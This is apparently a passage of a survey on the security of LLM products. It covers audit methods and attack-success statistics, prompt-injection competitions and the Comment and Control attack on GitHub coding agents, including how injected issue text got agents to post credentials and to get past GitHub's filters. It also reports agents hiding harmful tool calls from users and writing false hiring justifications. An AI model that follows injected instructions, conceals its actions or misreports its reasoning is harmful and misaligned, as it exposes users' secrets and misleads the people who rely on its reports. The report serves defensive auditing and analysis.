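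Unprotected traffic still reveals information about users' requests. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. They identified which of six kinds of request a user had made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. For teams of agents working together, they identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran the models themselves, so their results do not show whether the vendors' repairs work. Padding also does not hide timing. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of another attack, which exploits a technique for speeding up replies and recognised prompts from a set of 50 with over 75% accuracy.

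The company that runs the servers can best prevent this leak, because it decides how to send the replies. That company may be the model provider or, as with the models in Microsoft's data centres, the application vendor. Microsoft suggests that worried users turn off word-by-word replies where they can, or use a virtual private network, but few users are likely to know about the leak.

### Records left open

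If a company leaves a database open to the internet, or a user shares a chat through a public link, anyone who finds the address can read it. The company has to restrict access to its database. For shared chats, the vendor decides how clearly to warn the user and whether search engines can list the page.

A chatbot can also expose records that outsiders cannot reach directly. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a case that Sumit Shah published in November 2025. A public chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a program that looked up the orders, but nothing checked whether an order belonged to the person asking. Shah obtained other customers' email addresses and delivery details, sometimes for several orders at once. The order numbers were a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million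 to try, and nothing limited the number of attempts.

The case rests on Shah's own account, but the mistake is common on websites, where an attacker might change the order number in a web address instead of typing it into a chat. Whoever built the order lookup could have prevented the leak by checking that the order belonged to the person asking. A better model would not have reliably prevented it, because a request for an order's delivery address is normal when it comes from the customer who placed the order.

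### Old flaws in new software

Missing checks of this kind are common in the software around language models. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages. They found 295 notices from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools, though 35 of these concerned packages that had little to do with language models.

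The notices classify each flaw by its entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of software mistake. Shifat and colleagues counted 99 types. The largest group was injection, in which a program runs someone's input as a command or code. Code injection appeared 24 times, unsafe loading of outside data 22 times, and flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder 18 times. Missing login checks were also prominent in a random sample of 100 notices about relevant packages. The researchers found no type of coding mistake specific to language models. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when they collected the data.

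They also sorted the sample of 100 notices by OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, and 37 fitted more than one category. In one recurring pattern, an attacker's prompt influences what the model passes to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. The CWE label records that last mistake but not the model's part in the sequence.

A model's output can carry a cross-site scripting attack, in which an attacker gets a website to display text that the visitor's browser runs as a program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a 2024 demonstration in which the researcher Johann Rehberger gave DeepSeek's chat service an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. DeepSeek's page displayed the result without first converting it into plain characters, a usual precaution that would have prevented the attack. The browser therefore ran the script, which could read the token that kept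 the user logged in. An attacker would still have had to get the prompt into the victim's chat.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested another old flaw on seven models in April 2026. They built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that would fetch any web address, and ran it on the same computer as an administrative service that outsiders could not reach. They asked the assistant to fetch pages from that service, including one that listed users' personal details and one that deleted a user. Llama 3.3 70B complied in every trial, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview disclosed the user details in seven of ten trials and deleted the user in all ten. Each set of ten trials took place in a single conversation, so the trials were not independent, but the differences between models are large.

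All seven models ran inside the same flawed application, so a vendor that used one of the more cautious models might not have noticed the flaw until it changed models. The researchers recommend fixing the application itself so that it builds the web address from a valid event number instead of letting the model supply the address. They also recommend requiring a login for the administrative service.

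These cases support the view that developers have the same duties for familiar flaws as they do in other software, at least for the code around the model. The person who writes an order lookup must check who is asking, whether the request comes through a form or a chatbot. The advisory study is weaker evidence about language model products as a whole, because GitHub's notices cover open-source packages and provide little evidence about the models themselves or hosted products such as Copilot. None of the 100 notices in the sample concerned a leaked system prompt, although Serpa and colleagues extracted the code from 296 models. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk.

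Of these leaks, memorised text is the least like an ordinary software flaw. The provider cannot remove it by correcting a faulty line of code, because the text is encoded in the model as a whole. The provider can block some outputs or train a new model, but neither is much like a software update.

Even an old flaw such as SQL injection may need a different remedy. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries are not enough to stop it when the model, rather than a programmer, writes the command. The vendor still has to stop outsiders from running their own commands on its database, but it also needs to limit what any command can do, for example by giving the assistant an account with read-only access to certain tables.

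## How an audit is carried out and what its numbers mean

A security audit is a planned search for flaws in which a tester attacks a system and records what happens. The steps for auditing an office assistant built on a language model are much the same as for a website, but the results are harder to interpret because the same attack text may work once and fail the next time.

### The steps of an audit

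The tester first needs permission. For an office assistant, this may have to come from the employer, Microsoft and the connector's maker. The agreement sets out which accounts and features the tester may attack, and what to do if someone's real data appears. A tester who goes beyond the agreement may face legal action.

The tester next maps everything the assistant can read and everything it can do. In the false email example, the tester would start with the route from the stranger's email to the budget and out through the Jira ticket. The map should also include unintended ways for data to leave, such as the images in EchoLeak.

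The tester also has to decide what the imagined attacker knows and controls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant would know much less, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

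Testers plant fake secrets, such as an invented password in a test mailbox, to avoid exposing real data. A random code is better because a model cannot guess it, so if the code appears on the tester's server, it must have come from where the tester put it. Serpa and colleagues likewise hid a 16-character code in each system prompt.

Some testers then write attacks by hand, reading each reply before adjusting the next attempt, while others automate the search. SecurityWeek describes an automated method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a program writes candidate prompts, tries them on the target, discards the weak ones and develops the promising ones until one succeeds. Testers can use it without knowing how the target model works.

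When an attack seems to succeed, the tester has to check what actually happened, because the assistant's own account is poor evidence. It may report sending a file it never sent, or send the file without mentioning it. The tester can look for the planted code in the attacker's inbox, or compare the finished ticket with the employee's request. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model separately judged whether the agent's final reply hid the call from the user.

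Auditors also need to run each attack more than once, because a single failure is very weak evidence that the attack cannot work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half of the reruns worked. A single success is still enough to show that an attack is possible.

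Finally, the tester writes a report that lets the vendor reproduce the problem. It should give the date and product version, the attacker's assumed access, the text of the attack and its effect. It should also give the number of failed attempts, because without it nobody can work out how often the attack succeeds.

### What outsiders and insiders can establish

An outsider with an ordinary account can prove that a flaw exists but often cannot determine its cause or extent. A tester with the source code and logs can usually learn more about both.

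| Question | Outsider with an ordinary account | Tester with source code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack work? | Can test it on accounts the tester controls | Can test it and trace each step |
| Is a leaked system prompt genuine? | Usually needs the vendor to confirm it | Can compare it with the original |
| Which safeguard failed? | Has to infer this from what gets through | Can often find the decision in the logs |
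| Does the same data have other ways out? | Finds only the ones that trial and error uncovers | Can list the tools and outgoing connections in the code |
| Has anyone already used the flaw? | Cannot tell | May find traces, if the vendor kept records |

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) checked with the vendor when a product printed what looked like its system prompt, because they could not tell whether the text was real or hallucinated.

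Outsiders do have one advantage in that they test the product customers use, with all its filters in place. An insider may work on a test version that lacks some of them. A customer company's own tester falls between the two, because they know the company's permissions and documents but not Microsoft's code.

Google says it uses both internal and external programmes, including specialised teams that simulate attackers, to find and catalogue new attacks on Gemini in its office products.

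### What a success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal, so it depends on how strictly the tester defines that goal. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its success rate was 8.5%. A company worried about deleted files might care more about the 16%.

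*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used two definitions of a successful attack. Human contestants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's. The same agent could therefore look safer against human attacks than against automated ones simply because the scoring differed.

Even a low attack success rate can favour a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the system resists 99% of attempts. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, applies similar reasoning to ordinary use, where moderate success rates add up to a substantial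 risk as agents run more often.

A test with no successes puts an upper limit on the success rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be close to 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

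Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A real attacker learns from failures and changes the text, so later attempts may be much more likely to work than the ones in the test. An attacker who has found a text that works can also send it to thousands of people. A success rate from a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for either case, which is why researchers also test defences against attackers who adapt.

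The calculations also don't cover a model that changes after the test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, an update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If an assistant switches to each new model as it appears, its audit could be out of date within weeks.

### Audits of commercial applications

Liu and colleagues carried out an early audit of many commercial products. They chose 36 applications from a directory of popular AI tools, including writing assistants, chatbots and business analysis tools. They first tested ten of these with the injection techniques known at the time, which partly worked on only two. Many applications treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, so a command to ignore the instructions just produced an analysis of that command.

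The researchers then built a tool called HouYi. It used an application's normal replies to infer its purpose, and generated a prompt meant to make the model treat the application's task as finished and the attacker's request as a new question. If an attempt failed, the tool changed the prompt and tried again.

The researchers tried to make each of 36 applications do five things: reveal its system prompt, write unrelated code, add a phrase to its output, write spam and ask users for personal information. They tested each goal five times, checked the results by hand and did not count server errors as successes. They classed an application as vulnerable if at least one goal succeeded, and 31 of the 36 (86%) were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, which then had more than 20 million users.

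Of the five applications that resisted, three used models specialised for a narrow task, one processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and one passed the output to a speech program. Their resistance seems to have come mainly from how the vendors designed the products, and may have been partly accidental.

The 86% figure comes from tests in which the attacker was the user. The study excluded attacks through outside documents or web pages. The main harm it demonstrated was to the application vendors, since a competitor could copy their prompts and a stranger could use their paid model access for free. It did not test whether an attacker could steal another customer's data. The study dates from 2023, and the applications were not a random sample.

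More recent audits of commercial products have tended to examine one vendor at a time. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) reported that the security company Tenable had found three flaws in Google's Gemini products, in a cloud assistant, a search personalisation model and a browsing tool. Google has fixed all three. Such an audit can lead directly to repairs, but it can't show what share of products on the market have similar flaws. A new study on the scale of HouYi, with attacks through documents and email, would help to estimate that share.

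### Public attack competitions

Competitions produce far more attacks than a single team could. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several model providers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and contestants attempted goals such as obtaining another patient's medical records. Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and government experts could review appeals.

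The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4%. The paper also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, which it defines as a share of user sessions rather than attempts. By that measure, attacks through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Every model repeatedly broke its rules, and Gray Swan gave success rates from 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models.

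The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per type of forbidden behaviour, the attacks made the models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules for nearly all types. These rates are much higher because the organisers had already filtered out the attacks that failed, as a well-informed attacker would.

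Dziemian and colleagues describe a successor competition devoted to attacks through outside data. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% overall). The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, participants had to trick an agent sorting a user's email into marking an urgent contract deadline as read and leaving it out of its summary.

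Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). For each model, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Some of the difference between models could be due to who attacked which one, since a few skilled contestants produced many of the successes. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

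An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. If nobody succeeded in a scenario with that many attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 1%, by the calculation above.

NIST, the US standards agency, regards such competitions as a unique way to assess security under attack. Its AI centre took part in this one. The competitions are better for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed. The contestants knew more than most attackers would, but had only one turn to manipulate the agent. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, all of which now have successors.

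The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds held up to August 2026 and a new public contest against "production agent harnesses", the software around a model in a finished product. Earlier rounds used simulated tools and web pages, so the new contest should show more about what application vendors' own safeguards contribute.

### What model providers report

Model providers also publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's cards show a clear difference between results for direct attacks and for indirect attacks, which come through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often on indirect ones. OpenAI described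 its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's October update reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. That is roughly one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks. The indirect rate is more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' email. If each indirect attack independently had a one-in-35 chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

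In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark made by Gray Swan. A benchmark from another company is better evidence than a test the provider designed alone, because the provider has less freedom to choose attacks its model resists. On Anthropic's wider tests of malicious attacks on agents, Mythos 5 performed about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

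Google used a harder kind of test, running Tree of Attacks with Pruning in an email scenario. SecurityWeek reports that the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, and Dziemian and colleagues found a further improvement in a newer one. When they ran 2,679 attacks from their competition on Google's models, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

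These figures are good evidence that models have become more resistant, but they cannot be used to rank the three companies. Google's 53.6% comes from a search that kept improving its attacks against the target, so comparing it with OpenAI's failure rate of 2.87% would be misleading.

It also matters who runs the tests. In March 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic had disclosed this itself, along with a finding that persistent attackers could get past its defences more than half the time. The disclosure helps outsiders judge the results, but the results would be easier to trust if someone else had checked the software.

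A system card mostly describes the model, so an application vendor cannot rely on it to reveal flaws in the surrounding software, such as the one behind CoSnitch.

### Attacks that common tests miss

A low success rate is less reassuring if the test leaves out the attacks people use. Damianakis and Psounis studied this with PIAtlas, which sorts injections into six classes by how their text influences the model. One attack can belong to several classes. They classified 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with active defences.

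| What the text does | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of LLMail-Inject attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes an instruction | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted source, such as the system prompt | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises its wording | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a social reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| Invents a situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

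The largest gap is in disguised wording, such as encoded or altered text. A filter that recognises only plain English could catch most of the benchmark attacks and still miss much of what the competitors tried. The attack on Grok, which used encrypted instructions, shows that this can matter in a real product.

Damianakis and Psounis also looked at four agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences. Each covered only two to four of the six classes, and none contained an attack that invents a situation or role. LLMail-Inject competitors seldom used that class either, but in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a template presenting the agent's task as a simulation succeeded, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios.

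The researchers used a language model to sort the attacks into classes, and its choices agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 300. A more important limitation is that most attacks in LLMail-Inject failed, so the percentages show what people tried against a defence, which may differ from what worked. LLMail-Inject also involved only email. Still, the gaps are large enough to support the researchers' advice that benchmarks should report which classes they cover and include attacks from people who can adapt to a defence.

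### When the same instruction is legitimate

Most of these tests assume that everyone agrees on which instructions are attacks, but inside a company that can depend on who gives them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) examines a system that uses a language model to screen job applications. A human resources administrator may be allowed to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. The same instruction from an ordinary recruiter is an attempt to exceed the recruiter's authority.

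Roy and colleagues built the system themselves and tested four openly available models on 56 invented CVs for 14 jobs. In one test, an unauthorised user told the model to remove a required qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the system prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models obeyed the user about 65% of the time.

The researchers then tried two kinds of restriction. One barred everyone from changing the rules, and the other allowed only certain users to change them. Each reduced unauthorised compliance to 6%, so a test that measured only attacks would have given them the same score, even though the first also prevents administrators from making legitimate exceptions.

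With the second restriction, the application supplied the user's identity separately from the message, so a recruiter could not gain authority just by claiming to be an administrator. The researchers also marked the user's words by replacing the spaces between them with a special character. This reduced unauthorised compliance to about 1%, while three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request.

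Candidates can also attack the system by hiding instructions in their CVs. These attacks worked up to 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time with the best controls. The controls helped some models more than others. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed hidden instructions when the system warned it about them and marked the text of the CV.

Roy and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, it also introduced a new problem in the justification, such as recording a missing qualification as present. This also happened in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision did not change. An auditor who looked only at decisions would have missed those eight, and a false record could mislead whoever reviews the application later.

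The researchers did not test attackers who adapt or a commercial hiring product, so their percentages may not apply to such a product. A vendor cannot complete this kind of audit alone, because the employer has to specify who may waive which requirements before anyone can tell whether the system obeyed the right person. The vendor has to make sure the application checks that person's identity, since the model cannot do so from the text of a message.

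## Why the same flaw appears at several vendors

An audit of one product can reveal a flaw that many others share. The HouYi attack, for instance, worked on most of the commercial applications its developers tested. Flaws spread in several ways, and in only some of these cases could a single company fix the flaw for everyone.

| How the flaw spreads | Who could repair it for everyone |
|---|---|
| Vendors separately make the same design choice | Usually nobody; each vendor has to change its own product |
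| The same attack works on different models | Nobody; each provider has to train its own model |
| Several products use one model | The model provider, once the products switch to a better version |
| Several products use one protocol or library | Its maintainers, once the products install the update |
| Many websites use one plugin | The plugin's maker, immediately if it also runs the software |

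### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University had helped him extend it from the first agent to the other two. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

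GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, almost anyone can file an issue, which reports a bug or asks for a change, or open a pull request, which proposes new code. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that can run programs automatically when someone does either. One of those programs may be an AI agent that reviews the code or sorts the issues.

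The agent reads text from strangers on a computer that also holds the project's credentials, such as the key that gives it paid access to a model. It can run commands on that computer and post the results on GitHub. This setup meets the three conditions for data theft that Willison described, and an attacker can use GitHub both to send the agent instructions and to collect the stolen data. Guan named the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked computers.

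Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, let the model use any tool, and gave the model's commands access to all the credentials. Guan put instructions in a title, and Claude followed them and listed the credentials in a public comment as a "security finding". The credentials also appeared in the GitHub Actions log, which few people read.

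The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Guan added a fake section of "trusted" content after the real text of an issue processed by Google's Gemini CLI Action. Gemini treated the section as authoritative and posted its own key as a comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. It starts work only when someone on the project assigns it an issue, so Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. A developer would see a harmless request and assign it to Copilot.

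GitHub had also added three protections around the model. The first removed credentials from the commands that Copilot ran, but Copilot could still find them in other programs on the same computer. The second searched Copilot's work for text that looked like a credential, but missed the credentials because Copilot had encoded them. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved sites, but GitHub was one of those sites, so Copilot could publish the credentials in a pull request.

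The attack on pull requests is limited because GitHub Actions, by default, withholds credentials when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Some projects change this setting, but Guan does not estimate how many. He also does not report a theft from anyone else's project.

Guan calls Comment and Control the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major AI agents. HouYi had already shown that similar injections could work on many products, but its attacker was the user. In Comment and Control, the victims are the people who run the project, and the attack works on two of the three agents without any action from them.

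The vendors built similar agents for the same job and gave them similar access. There is no sign that they copied faulty code from each other. Guan blames the decision to put powerful tools and secrets in the same place as untrusted text. Each vendor could correct that in its own agent, for example by letting a review agent read code but not run commands.

GitHub could do more than the other two because all three agents run on its service. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub published plans in March to limit which credentials each task receives and to add a firewall for outgoing connections. Limiting credentials would help every agent on GitHub Actions. The firewall would probably help less against this attack, since the stolen data never has to leave GitHub.

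### How the three vendors responded

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan, but they disagreed about how serious the problem was. The table combines Guan's account with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Vendor | Classification | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
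| Google | Valid report | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub | Known limitation of the design | $500 | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access to credentials |

Anthropic gave the flaw a severity score near the maximum and paid the least for it. It received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, which can give access to a project's code. When Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4.

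Anthropic also told Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A vendor can reasonably limit a product to trusted contributors. But outsiders' pull requests are among those that most need a security review, and a project might well install the agent to review them. A note in the documentation is weak protection if the software still accepts those requests.

GitHub first closed the report, saying the problem was known and that it could not reproduce it. Guan then examined Copilot's code and found the filter that was supposed to keep credentials from the agent's commands. This was good evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent such a leak, and the company reopened the report.

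None of these responses removed the access that made the attack possible. Google's warnings did not change which tools Gemini could use. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used, but he points out that other commands can obtain the same information. He did not test a complete attack after Anthropic's change, so his claim that the method still works in principle is plausible but unproven.

### Whether the vendors told the public

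The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number to Guan's findings. This matters most to projects that have pinned their agent to an old version, because security scanners look for CVE numbers and would not warn the project without one.

That report needs qualifying in Google's case, because on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory about the same agent. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which covers two problems. Gemini CLI, the program inside the agent, automatically trusted settings files in a project's folder, even if a stranger had supplied them. It also ignored users' lists of permitted commands when they let it act without asking for approval. Google warned that an attacker could exploit the second problem through prompt injection in issues, and advised projects set to use an old version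 to upgrade.

This is close to what Guan had shown, but it is not clearly a notice of the same flaw. Google credits researchers from Novee Security and Pillar Security and does not mention Guan.

The CVE catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE operates, added records for agents of this kind from both Anthropic and Google, with CVE-2026-54316 for Claude Code on 23 June and CVE-2026-12537 for Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action the next day.

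MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) describes an unusual way to steal data through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude Code could open any page on the site without asking the user, because Anthropic had approved the whole site, including pages that an attacker could create. An attacker who could place text in Claude's context could make it download certain files, then read the stolen data from changes in Hugging Face's download count for each file. The record gives a severity of 6.0 and lists the versions that need an update. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, Anthropic had published its own advisory ten days earlier.

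MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the Google flaw the maximum severity of 10. The record links to the April advisory but describes only the malicious settings file, so someone who read only the record would not learn about the prompt injection problem.

There is only weak evidence that the criticism in April changed the vendors' practice. Anthropic already used CVE numbers for some flaws, since The Next Web's article mentions three earlier CVE records for another of its products. Both June records concern a specific software mistake that a later version corrects. Neither covers Copilot Agent or the flaws Guan reported. The vendors may still be reluctant to assign a CVE number when the problem is that a model followed a stranger's instructions, for reasons related to the rules for CVE records.

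The pattern continued in August, when Novee, whose researchers had reported both flaws, presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue from an untrusted person could compromise a project's automated work.

Coding agents also share riskier behaviours largely unrelated to issues or pull requests. Most of the agents that Manifold Security examined identify the project they are in at startup by running commands from git, a program that tracks changes to code. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes how an attacker could exploit this behaviour to run code with all the user's privileges.

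### How to measure transfer between models

An attack transfers if text that works on one model also works on another. Some transfer is to be expected because providers train their models on similar text and teach all of them to follow instructions.

To measure how often the same attacks work on two products, a tester has to run each attack on both and record the results. Suppose that out of 200 attacks, 20 work on product A and 10 work on product B, including 8 that work on both.

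| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Fails on A | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

An attack chosen at random has a 10 in 200 chance of working on B, or 5%. Of the 20 attacks that work on A, 8 also work on B, or 40%. An attack that works on A is therefore eight times as likely to work on B as one chosen at random. If the two results were independent, the tester would expect only one attack to work on both (200 × 10% × 5%).

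Attacks can transfer more often in one direction than the other. Eight of the ten attacks that work on B also work on A, so an attacker who succeeds on B has an 80% chance of succeeding on A with the same attack. An attacker may therefore do better by developing an attack on the more resistant product and then trying it on the weaker one.

With so few successes, the 40% is only a rough estimate. If the 20 attacks are a random sample of those that work on A, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The calculation also does not show why the attacks transfer. The products might use the same model, or some of the attacks might have had easier goals. A tester can partly check the second explanation by comparing attacks with the same goal.

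Calculating how often attacks transfer from one model to another requires the number that worked on both, not just each model's total success rate. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two of Google's models, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. If every attack that worked on the newer model also worked on the older one, an attack that succeeded on the older model would have a 36% chance of succeeding on the newer one (16 ÷ 45). If the results were unrelated, the chance would be 16%.

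Serpa and colleagues' study of leaked system prompts is more direct evidence that one attack can work across vendors. Their request for a French translation succeeded against about a third of the models they could test. The models came from many companies, although some were probably closely related.

Attacks involving agents can transfer too. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the template that presented the task as a simulation worked on several model families. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 the browser security company LayerX used one technique to get several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak credentials. A browser test cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the software around it, so the browsers' similar design may also have contributed.

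Providers cannot repair each other's models, but they can share the attacks they find so that each can test and train its own model against them. A researcher who finds an attack on one model therefore has a good reason to report it to several providers.

### Products that share a model

Products that use the same model share its weaknesses. In the concert-ticket experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, Llama 3.3 70B requested forbidden pages in every trial. Another vendor that gave the same model a similar tool would probably have the same problem, even if it wrote all its own code.

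The model provider could help all these vendors by training a more resistant version. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can also withdraw the old version. It has less control over an open model such as Llama, because other companies run their own copies and may keep using them for years.

Two products that use the same model can differ in how vulnerable they are. One vendor might give the model access to a customer's mail, while another uses it only to summarise public web pages. The same injection could then steal data from the first product but only spoil a summary in the second. A better model would reduce both risks, but the first vendor could reduce its risk sooner by limiting the model's access.

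### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many companies now use to connect models to tools. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that a dangerous design choice in MCP had spread to all of these companies. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional.

An assistant can use MCP to start a tool as a program on the same computer. The command that starts it comes from a settings file or web form, and Anthropic's official software libraries run whatever command they receive. An attacker who can change the settings can run any command on the computer.

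OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several ways to get a harmful command into a product's settings. Some products let anyone enter settings through a web page without logging in. Windsurf, a program for writing code, was vulnerable to prompt injection. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a website could carry hidden instructions that made Windsurf's assistant add a harmful command to the settings file, and Windsurf then ran the command without asking the developer. OX found that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable, but only if the user did something first.

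OX says that developers had downloaded the affected software more than 150 million times and that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. The download count is a measure of popularity, since one developer may download the software many times and not every product that uses it lets outsiders change the settings. OX's tests are better evidence, because its researchers ran commands on six live services. They told ITPro (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*) that these services belonged to companies with paying customers. They also sent more than 30 reports to the makers of individual products.

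OX lists ten products with CVE entries, though two share the same number. It marks only three of the ten as repaired. OX mainly argues that repairing products one at a time is an inefficient way to deal with a shared problem. It wanted Anthropic to change the official libraries to run only approved commands, which it said would instantly protect every product built on them.

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. It considered the design a secure default and held that developers were responsible for checking the commands their products pass to it. LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behaviour was by design. In bdtechtalks' summary, they argue that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can connect.

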